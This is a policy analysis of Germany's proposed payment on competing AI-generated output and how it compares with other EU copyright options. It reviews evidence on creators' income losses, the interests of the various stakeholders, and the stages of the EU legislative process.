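The clearest evidence comes from freelance job sites. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu analysed about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for work that a language model can largely do, such as writing and programming, had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after image generators became popular.

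In a 2025 article for the Brookings Institution, Hui and Reshef found smaller losses among freelancers already working on the platform Upwork. Those in exposed occupations won 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less. Both studies cover only the early period of generative AI, so the losses are probably larger now.

Illustrators and photographers also sell finished pictures. Goldberg and Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025) studies a large online image marketplace that began accepting AI-generated pictures. Total sales rose, but the number of artists working without AI fell by roughly a quarter.

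In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared translator employment across 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. For each additional percentage point of growth in Google Translate use, translator employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that the country would otherwise have had about 28,000 more translation jobs. Most of that period came before chatbots, and few of these translators work on books.

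The evidence is weakest for music. Deezer estimated in late 2025 that AI-generated tracks drew about 0.5% of the streams on its service, and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, played by bots to collect royalties. Streaming services generally divide a pot of money according to plays, so even if all those streams had earned royalties, other musicians would have lost about €5 of every €1,000. Composers of jingles and background music probably face more direct competition, which streaming figures do not measure.

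GEMA, SACEM and CISAC commissioned forecasts of musicians' losses for 2028. In CISAC's forecast, people who translate dialogue for dubbing and subtitles have the largest share of their income at risk, at 56%.

In a 2025 survey by Clementine Collett at the University of Cambridge, 39% of the 258 published novelists who responded said generative AI had already reduced their income. Novelists who had lost income had more reason to respond, and few can be sure that AI caused the loss.

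As compensation for lost work, the German payment would often go to the wrong people. The largest measured losses are in routine commissioned work, but a copywriter whose product descriptions appear on a client's website without her name may have nothing to register with a collecting society. Meanwhile, a retired novelist with twelve books in print could qualify without having lost any readers to AI.

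### Authors and performers: money or control

De la Durantaye (2026), in *Stellungnahme*, writes that much of the debate stems from the fear that authors' own works will be used to build the applications that replace them. A payment would give authors some money but no way to prevent this.

Initiative Urheberrecht puts consent first in its *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026). It wants developers to pay for both training and outputs, but insists that payment cannot replace consent. It also wants payment for past training and urges quick action because limitation periods are running. For enforcement, it proposes group lawsuits, litigation funds and a presumption of use modelled on a French Senate bill of December 2025. A work would be presumed to have been used once some evidence made its use plausible.

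Initiative Urheberrecht expects that most rights holders would opt out if opting out worked, and argues that the default should therefore be opt-in. The best reply is that an opt-in rule would keep a little-known novelist's books out of training but do little else for her, because no developer would offer to license them. Initiative Urheberrecht's answer is collective licensing, including extended collective licences for journalism. Extended licences also cover people who never joined the collecting society, unless they object, so in practice they would bring back a kind of opt-out.

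Freelens, the photographers' association, argues that having to reserve their rights in machine-readable form overburdens self-employed authors, so developers can in effect use their pictures without consent or payment. Under the German plan, photographers who never managed to opt out would be paid, but developers could still use their pictures without consent.

Authors as a group could still get a poor bargain. If all novelists withheld their books, developers would miss them and might pay well. But each novelist knows that withholding only her own books would change nothing, so she gains by accepting any payment above zero. Legislators could therefore secure nearly all novels for AI training with a very low rate, and even if most authors stayed in, that would not show they considered the rate fair. Only an organisation able to withdraw many works at once could resist a low rate, which is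 one reason GEMA's blanket reservation of its members' rights matters.

The value of control also varies greatly between authors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors. In blind comparisons, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only instructions and examples. They preferred the AI versions after the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, at a median cost of 81 dollars. The texts were short excerpts, so the result does not show that a model could replace a whole novel. But an author with a distinctive style and loyal readers has a good reason to opt out even if nobody offers her a licence.

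Performers often do not have that choice. A session singer has usually transferred her rights in a recording to the record company. If the company opts out, she might lose the collective payment and depend on her contract for a share of any licence fee. The payment also would not help her stop a service from imitating her voice. *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe*, by ITIF, an American think tank that generally opposes restrictions on AI training, recommends using personality rights against such imitations. That seems sensible with or without the payment, because a singer whose imitated voice is used to sell a product she dislikes mainly wants that use to stop.

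### Why a major label would choose differently

A rights holder who cares about income and control would opt out if

chance of a licence × income from the licence + value of control > collective payment

HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 for a three-year licence, or about $830 a year. The earlier invented example assumed a payment of €30 a year. If dollars and euros are treated as equal, a novelist who puts no value on control would need about a 3.6% chance of getting such a licence for opting out to make financial sense. Very few novelists have had an offer like that, so most would do better to stay in. If the payment rose to €300 a year, she would need a 36% chance.

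A major label has a good chance of getting a licensing deal, and the income could be large. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, which also covers the display of current articles, could be worth $50 million a year, more than twice the €20 million that all providers together would owe in the same example. Labels also value control highly, as Universal's agreement with Udio shows.

The label can also afford to wait, because it has streaming income to live on while it negotiates. If it withdraws its recordings, a music generator loses many of the best-known songs. A developer has less reason to make an offer to a rights holder who will soon need the collective payment, because the developer would then get the works without a licence.

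It is harder to say whether medium-sized catalogue owners would gain or lose. An independent jazz label with 3,000 recordings, for example, would have too few for a developer to notice their absence. An equal share of the fund would be trivial for a business of that size, but if the label opted out in the hope of a deal, it might get nothing. It could do badly either way unless it licensed its recordings together with other small labels.

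Senftleben sees a clear trend towards individual licences, which the right to opt out encourages. ITIF warns that a mandatory collective scheme for training data would crowd out this young market and replace prices with bureaucratic allocation. The German plan avoids the worst of this because rightsholders who can sell licences may still do so. But it could lower the price of those licences. If a provider owed the full payment on outputs regardless of how many catalogues it had licensed, it would have less money and less incentive to license another.

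ITIF also concedes that if developers are willing to pay for good data, free training presumably lets them take something valuable without compensation. It asks the Commission to examine this in its impact assessment, but prefers voluntary licences and transparency to compulsory payment.

### Collecting societies

Collecting societies would gain members, tasks and influence even if individual authors gained little. They therefore have an interest in a broad definition of competing output and in a rule that only they may collect the money.

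ITIF expects the income from mandatory training licences to go mainly to large collecting societies and media groups, with little for individual creators. This is somewhat unfair to the societies, which do not keep the money as profit, belong to or act for their members, and are supervised by a public authority. They would also gain little at the rates in the earlier example. A 10% deduction would bring the societies combined €2 million a year, while GEMA alone took in more than €1.3 billion in 2024.

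The objection is stronger against how collecting societies distribute the money. Successful members tend to have more influence in many societies, and a plan that follows existing payouts would favour them. Legislators could limit the problem by capping deductions, requiring societies to publish what typical members receive, and reserving part of the fund for people with low incomes from their work. They could also let rights holders choose between several societies, but then each society would have to build its own system for the same small payments.

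The societies' interests also conflict with each other. A statutory payment at a low rate could undercut GEMA's 30% licence for AI music. VG Wort has no comparable licence for public chatbots, so it would have less to lose.

### AI companies in and outside Europe

German technology associations defend the present rules mainly on competitiveness grounds. Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright* (2026) describes a workable framework for text and data mining as essential digital infrastructure, needed for cybersecurity and healthcare as well as AI. In its *Evaluation of the DSM Directive* (2026), Bitkom complains of legal uncertainty, differing national rules and disproportionate burdens on start-ups and smaller companies. Its *Digital Single Market DSM Copyright Directive* calls for putting the existing rules into practice without reopening the directive.

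These are good arguments against a general duty to license training data, but they are weaker against a payment on outputs, which would leave the mining itself free. A hospital that analyses medical papers or a security company that scans code for weaknesses doesn't generate anything that competes with a novel, so it should owe nothing.

eco cites the German government's expert commission on research and innovation, which considers good data the decisive bottleneck for AI development in Europe. A payment might actually ease that bottleneck, since rights holders would have a reason not to opt out. Developers would then get more European material for free and pay only when their services earned money. How much more is hard to predict, because the owners of the most valuable catalogues are the likeliest to stay out.

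ITIF predicts that developers facing compulsory training licences would avoid European data, leaving European languages and cultures poorly represented in leading models. A payment on outputs would not create that incentive, because a provider would owe the same for a detective story generated in Copenhagen whether or not its model had ever processed a Danish novel. However, the duty to prove compliance might lead a cautious developer to drop a source of Danish texts because it could not document every opt-out.

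ITIF accepts that the harm AI outputs do to rights holders is real, but wants remedies to target systems that deliver substantially the same content as the original. It would rely on existing copyright law for close copies and would not apply the opt-out to AI outputs. This would make it easier to tell who has been harmed, but it would not cover a new song in a familiar style, which is the central case for the German plan.

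American companies would probably pay most of the money, but the payment could be a heavier burden for a European company. At a rate of 5% on the 40% of revenue that comes from competing output, a provider would owe 2% of its EU revenue. An American provider that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would therefore owe 0.4% of its worldwide revenue, while a European start-up that earned four fifths of its revenue there would owe 1.6%. The start-up would also have fewer lawyers and accountants to handle the paperwork. However, the payment would not put it at a disadvantage on any particular sale in Europe, because its American rival would owe the same rate on that sale.

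Exempting small companies would help start-ups and cost the fund little, since start-ups earn a small part of the revenue. But it would also raise the same trade objection that was made to France's digital tax.

### Open-weight developers

In a June submission, Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, argues that detailed licensing duties for training data would shut start-ups and open-source developers out of the market because only a few very large companies could afford worldwide licences. The argument is convincing in the case of anyone who gives a model away, because they would have to pay for a training licence before the model had earned any money.

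These developers would fare much better if the charge were a share of revenue from outputs, since those who run no service would owe nothing. But if the charge included a minimum fee for each user, a charity offering an open model for free might have to close its service or limit access.

The duty of proof is the greater danger for open-weight developers. A volunteer project may have trained its model on datasets whose compilers kept few records, and it cannot recover the cost of an audit from customers. If it withdrew the model from the EU, copies would remain on thousands of computers and on download sites elsewhere. A careful German company might stop using the model while a less careful competitor kept using it. Lighter rules for non-commercial developers would reduce this problem. Those rules should not exempt large companies that publish open weights, often to attract customers to their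 other services.

### Users and prices

If a provider passed the payment on to its customers, as Cornelißen expects, and kept the same income from each subscription, the new price would be

old price ÷ (1 − rate × competing share)

If the payment were 5% on a competing share of 40%, a €20 monthly chatbot subscription would rise to about €20.41, or by roughly €5 a year. A music generator that paid 30% on everything would have to raise a $10 subscription to $14.29. Competition might force providers to absorb part of the payment. Customers who could easily switch to a model on their own computer would be the most able to resist a price increase, and customers locked into an office package would be the least able.

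The price increase would only loosely reflect how customers use the service. A bank whose staff use a chatbot only for spreadsheets would pay the same higher subscription as an agency that uses it to write advertisements. Providers could set separate prices for different tasks, but most would probably find a uniform increase simpler. Users of free services might instead see more advertising or tighter limits.

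Many creators also use generative AI. An illustrator with one chatbot subscription might pay €5 more a year and receive €30 from the fund. If she opted out, she would still pay the €5 but receive nothing.

Euroconsumers defends the TDM exception because it expects restrictions on training to reduce choice and raise prices, but it recommends dealing with creators' compensation when AI systems earn money. That is closer to a payment on outputs than anything the technology associations propose, though it is not an endorsement of the German plan. Euroconsumers wants any new legislation to wait for a thorough assessment of the existing rules. It also objects to withholding opted-out works from developers because the gaps could bias their models, whereas Germany wants to strengthen the opt-out.

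Price increases of this size would do little to bring work back to people. A Suno song that costs two cents would cost just under three at the 30% rate. For it to cost as much as a €200 jingle from a composer, a percentage payment would have to take about 99.99% of the generator's revenue. At any realistic rate, songwriters would get some money from the companies that compete with them, but most clients who now choose the cheaper song would still choose it.

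## What stage has the EU copyright review reached, and which options compete with Germany's?

The Commission is still gathering evidence and has not drafted a law. It plans to present a legislative package in the second quarter of 2027, so supporters of a payment on AI outputs have until roughly that spring to get it into the draft. Neither the Commission nor Parliament has endorsed such a payment, and both have shown more interest in licensing.

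### From Parliament's resolution to the Commission's reply

On 10 March 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI with 460 votes in favour, based on a report by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. Eight governments quoted its main findings in a note to the other member states, *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (Council of the EU, 2026). Parliament saw "evidence of the widespread violation of copyright rules by GenAI providers", including the use of pirated sources and disregard for opt-outs. It considered current law insufficient for licensing works to generative AI and wanted an additional legal framework to restore rights holders' bargaining power.

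Voss's report proposed a General Copyright Protection Regulation, transparency duties and a register of opt-outs run by the EU Intellectual Property Office, according to IPPT's *EU-Report and motion on copyright and generative AI* (2026). It also called for fair remuneration. But Parliament rejected a global licence that would let developers train their systems in return for a flat-rate payment. This could cause trouble for Germany, because opponents could easily present its plan as the same bargain. Unlike under a global licence, rights holders could still opt out, but those who stayed in would accept free training in exchange for a share of a general fund.

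The resolution is not binding, because only the Commission can propose EU copyright legislation. In May the Commission opened a call for evidence, an early request for views on a planned measure, and received 442 responses. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* points out that opening the call confirmed the Commission's intention to legislate on copyright again.

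Culture ministers discussed the subject on 12 May. In their note, Germany and seven other states asked only for a thorough assessment of the law and an exchange of views. Spain's minister, Ernest Urtasun, wanted the EU to clarify the scope of the rule that allows copying without permission, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration*. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI and Copyright* that France took little part and its culture minister did not attend.

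In its reply to Parliament this spring, the European Commission promised to examine whether the TDM exceptions still suit current conditions and whether copyright law needs adjusting. It will look for ways to help rights holders and AI companies agree on licences, and to strengthen rights holders' position when developers misuse their works. The Commission says payment should reflect a work's market value and AI companies should get legitimate access to good material. It does not mention a levy or a payment on outputs.

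The Commission acknowledges that AI can take customers away from the people whose work it uses, but only for news. It will assess whether current law can limit the "adverse substitutive effects" of techniques such as retrieval. For other outputs, it plans to study how technology can prevent, detect and remove content that infringes copyright. That study would not cover a new AI-generated Schlager song that copies nobody's work, which is the case where Germany most needs a new rule.

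It is also hard to respect market value, as the Commission wants, while paying every novelist, because a single little-known novel has almost no market value as training material. Germany's plan avoids this problem by charging for what the finished system generates, although equal shares of the proceeds could still be small.

The Commission is due to present an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors in the first quarter of 2027, before the legislative package. Schlinger (2026) reports in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* that members of Parliament adopted a recommendation on the strategy on 1 December, with 21 votes in favour and three abstentions. The small number of votes suggests a committee vote. A strategy cannot give authors a claim to payment, but it may show which approach the Commission favours a few months before the bill.

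### An evaluation and a separate initiative

The call for evidence covers the Commission's evaluation of whether the 2019 Copyright Directive has worked, and a "targeted initiative for a better copyright environment for European creativity and innovation", which would contain the new legislation. Wolters Kluwer reports that the Commission does not currently expect to reopen the text of the 2019 directive.

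A payment on outputs would therefore fit best in the targeted initiative. A new directive could create the claim, name the providers that owe it and use the existing opt-out to determine who qualifies, without amending Article 4. Compensation for training would fit less well, because it would charge for a use that Article 4 permits for free. Requiring permission before training would reverse Article 4. The separation is political, since a new directive can always amend an older one, but it gives the German proposal a small advantage over options that would have to change the exception.

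Besides AI, the targeted initiative covers online piracy of live events, payments for recordings by performers from outside the EU, and the use of protected material in research. Combining these issues could help Germany if other governments accepted its proposed AI payment in return for something they wanted on sports piracy or research. It could also delay the AI payment while negotiators argue about payments to American performers.

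It is unclear from press reports whether the German paper responds to the Commission's call for evidence or to a later consultation, and accounts differ on when the call closed. According to the note from the eight governments, the Commission had announced a public consultation for summer 2026. The paper more likely responds to that consultation, because it surfaced only at the end of November and the Commission normally keeps a call for evidence open for four weeks and a public consultation for twelve. Governments sometimes respond late, however, so the timing is not proof. Either way, the paper would feed into the preparation of the same initiative.

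### Training and use at the time of the request

In its critique, Wolters Kluwer accepts that the EU should legislate but objects that the Commission treats the use of works by AI as one thing, when training a model and feeding an article into a finished system are legally and economically different.

During training, nobody can calculate what one work is worth to the model. Researchers have tried to trace a model's behaviour to individual training texts with influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if a text had more or less weight in training. The method does not yet scale to the largest collections. Some developers also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, so the original works are not in the new model's training data. And a developer trains a given model only once, so training involves no continuing uses to bill for.

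With retrieval, by contrast, the provider can count each answer as a separate transaction, and the publisher can put the article behind a paywall. This is why most known licensing deals involve retrieval.

Mediation or arbitration over licences, an option in the call for evidence, would therefore work much better for retrieval than for training. An arbitrator would have no basis for pricing one novel among billions of training texts, and the result would be either a blanket licence or an unworkable number of cases. Wolters Kluwer expects that any payment for training will have to come from a collective model resembling a levy.

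The German payment falls between the two. It becomes due each time a system generates competing content, so what the provider owes depends on a recurring activity that an auditor can measure. But the recipients would be people who left their works open for training, and their individual contributions are as hard to trace as ever. The collecting societies would still have to work out whom to pay.

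The German plan also works well for distillation. Suppose a developer trains a story generator only on stories that another company's model wrote. A fee based on the novels the developer copied would be zero, but the developer would still pay under the German plan because the generator's stories compete with novels.

The government treats news summaries separately, which partly follows the distinction the critique recommends. That separation would be lost if the definition of competing output also covered retrieved news, because a publisher might then claim from the general fund for uses that could be priced individually under a licence. The legislation could prevent this by excluding answers for which the provider has already paid the source.

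### What did the 15 states ask for?

The number of states backing the 20 November appeal grew quickly. On 17 November, Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported that Germany and 10 other states supported it. Two days later, Burnod (2026), in *IA et droit d’auteur*, expected 12 in all and reported that rights holders were urging President Macron and the French government to support a European initiative. When culture ministers met on 20 November, 15 states backed the appeal, including France.

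Wolfram Weimer, Germany's federal commissioner for culture and media, led the appeal. It asks the Commission to present a proposal as soon as possible that includes appropriate payment when AI companies use creative works. According to Hesse, Weimer also called for more transparency about training data and better enforcement of existing rights, but said AI companies should keep lawful access to protected material. Schlinger quotes Weimer's office referring to the initiative by almost the same name as the Commission's targeted initiative. The 15 states therefore seem to want the Commission to speed up a measure it was already preparing.

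The accounts of the appeal mention no payment on outputs. Weimer said that whoever uses creative work must pay for it appropriately. A government could meet that demand through licences, a fee for training or the German payment. The written statement that dpa reported a week later is much more specific, and there is no sign that the other 14 governments have agreed to it.

Many governments earlier favoured EU measures to improve the licensing of works for AI training, according to the Council presidency's November 2025 summary of their answers to a questionnaire. They suggested collective licensing, arbitration and stronger rules on transparency and enforcement (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries show support for ‘additional measures’ for AI copyright licensing*). Some of these governments might also accept a payment on outputs, since a collecting society could handle both the licences and the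 payment. But a finance or digital ministry that accepts voluntary collective licences may object to a compulsory charge on every AI service.

Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that Germany was also behind a 3 December appeal by 13 countries to revise EU copyright rules so that AI companies pay creators. It is unclear how this appeal relates to the one by 15 states, so the lower number does not show that support had fallen.

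### Five alternatives

The table compares how the German plan and the rival options would affect a novelist who has never opted out or signed a licence, and a songwriter who loses a commission to an AI song that copies no existing work.

| Option | Who backs it | Can developers train without permission? | When is money owed? | The novelist | The songwriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before training | Initiative Urheberrecht, Staats | No | When a developer takes a licence | Controls her books, but is paid only if an individual or collective licence covers them | Gets nothing for the lost commission without a separate payment on outputs |
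| Statutory licence for training | The scholars Geiger and Iaia; Wolters Kluwer favours a similar model if training is to be paid for | Yes | When a developer trains a model | Shares in the money | May be paid for training, but not for the competing song |
| Presumption of use | Supporters of the French bill, Initiative Urheberrecht | Yes, unless the rights holder opts out | When a claim succeeds or the developer settles | Usually gets nothing, because the use was lawful | Gets nothing |
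| Stronger opt-out and more licensing | Many member states; the Commission is leaning this way | Yes, unless the rights holder opts out | When a developer takes a licence | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |
| No change | eco, Bitkom | Yes, unless the rights holder opts out | When a developer takes a licence | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |
| Payment on outputs | German government | Yes, unless the rights holder opts out | When a system generates competing content | Shares in the money | Shares in the money if he has not opted out |

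Requiring permission before training would be the clearest break with present law. Legislators could do this by adding one sentence that excludes generative AI from Article 4, and the Court of Justice could achieve much the same result by ruling that the exception never covered such training. Spain wants to clarify the exception, which might lead to a permission requirement but could equally confirm that training is allowed. The option would give authors real control, but developers would have to find and pay the owners of a huge number of works or leave those works out. Only collective licensing could make that manageable. The option's main supporters also want a payment on outputs, so they could vote for the German plan as their second choice.

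A statutory licence would let every developer train on protected works but require them to pay. It comes closest to the German plan in its effect on the novelist, who would be paid without negotiating. Authors who object to AI would do worse, because a true statutory licence takes away their right to refuse. Payment would also be due for training, so a start-up that trained a model but never found a customer would still owe money, whereas under the German plan it would owe nothing. An established company might prefer the training fee, which it could pay once, however much its sales grew.

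Like any compensation for training, the fee would not cover models trained outside the EU unless legislators made paying it a condition for selling them in Europe. Legislators would then have to calculate the fee from training they could not supervise, whereas revenue from European users is easier to check.

A presumption of use is the option that has advanced furthest. Burnod reported that the French bill, named after Senator Laure Darcos, was on the National Assembly's agenda for 19 November. The presumption's great advantage is that a single country can adopt it, because national law largely governs how parties prove their case. French authors could therefore benefit years before any EU payment. But the presumption would not bind courts in other member states, and it would do little for authors who had never opted out.

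The German payment would go to those authors, so France could support both without contradicting itself. A joint package would also address the complaint that Germany's plan abandons authors who refuse to let their work be used for training.

Of the options that would change anything, a stronger opt-out with more licensing would alter existing law least. Its main technical component would be the opt-out registry that the Commission is studying. Requiring authors to register would risk breaching the Berne Convention's ban on formalities, and the Commission says it does not want to circumvent the convention. But if registration is voluntary and authors can also opt out in other ways, developers must still look for opt-outs elsewhere, which makes the registry less useful to them.

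Better opt-out tools would also do little to correct the imbalance between creators and AI developers. Wolters Kluwer argues that, seven years after the directive, the opt-out has failed to give creators bargaining power, partly for technical reasons and partly because most AI developers operate outside the EU. A register could fix only some of the technical problems.

There is one good argument for leaving the law alone that does not depend on the industry's interests. The Court of Justice has yet to decide Like Company v Google, and its judgment could redefine the exception that most of the other options rely on. Waiting a few months for the judgment would be sensible, and the Commission's timetable probably allows it. Waiting longer would leave the novelist unpaid, and the ruling may settle little if the judges follow Szpunar's advice not to answer the questions about training.

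### From a proposal to a law

Before proposing a law, the Commission must compare the options in an impact assessment, which the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews. An option that the Commission dismisses at this stage seldom returns later. How the Commission defines the problem therefore matters for Germany, because a payment on outputs will look irrelevant if the assessment covers only how to improve licensing, but will have few competing options if it also covers how to respond to competition from AI content.

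The commissioners then adopt the proposal and send it to Parliament, the Council and the national parliaments. The national parliaments have eight weeks to object that member states should handle the matter themselves. In the European Parliament, the Legal Affairs Committee would normally lead on copyright. It appoints a member to draft amendments and votes on them before the full Parliament does. At first reading, Parliament needs only a majority of the votes cast.

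A qualified majority in the Council requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Exactly 15 states supported the November appeal. Six of them (Germany, France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Austria) account for about 59% of the population. If the other five signatories of the May note (Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia) also joined in November, these 11 alone would just pass the population threshold. The group would then have enough votes to adopt a law, but a single abstention could leave it short because abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

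Culture ministers, who made the appeal, would probably not cast the decisive votes. The Council formation for the internal market and industry usually handles copyright. Economy ministers often sit there, and they may give more weight to the price of AI for European companies. A culture minister who signs a request for fair payment does not commit the rest of the government to a particular charge.

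The rules also make it harder to add the payment later. The Council must be unanimous to amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes, except in the final conciliation stage. If the draft contains no payment on outputs, Germany will have to persuade the Commission, a majority in Parliament and 14 other governments to accept one. In practice, the three institutions usually settle such points in informal negotiations called trilogues, where the Commission often gives way so that its bill can pass.

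If Parliament and the Council agree at first reading, the law can pass without further votes on amendments. Otherwise Parliament examines the Council's version at second reading, where it needs an absolute majority of its members, currently 361 of 720, to change or reject it. The 460 votes for Voss's resolution would have been enough, but members who backed its general call for fair pay might split over a tariff. If the two sides still disagree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each has six to eight weeks to find a joint text. Parliament and the Council must then both approve that text, or the bill fails.

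If the new law took as long as the 2019 directive, a proposal presented in June 2027 would become EU law in January 2030, and member states would write it into national law in about March 2032. A European election in mid-2029 would interrupt the negotiations, so the negotiators have a reason to finish by that spring. A regulation would apply without national legislation and could save up to two years, but collecting societies would still need time to agree on a tariff and find the people they have to pay.
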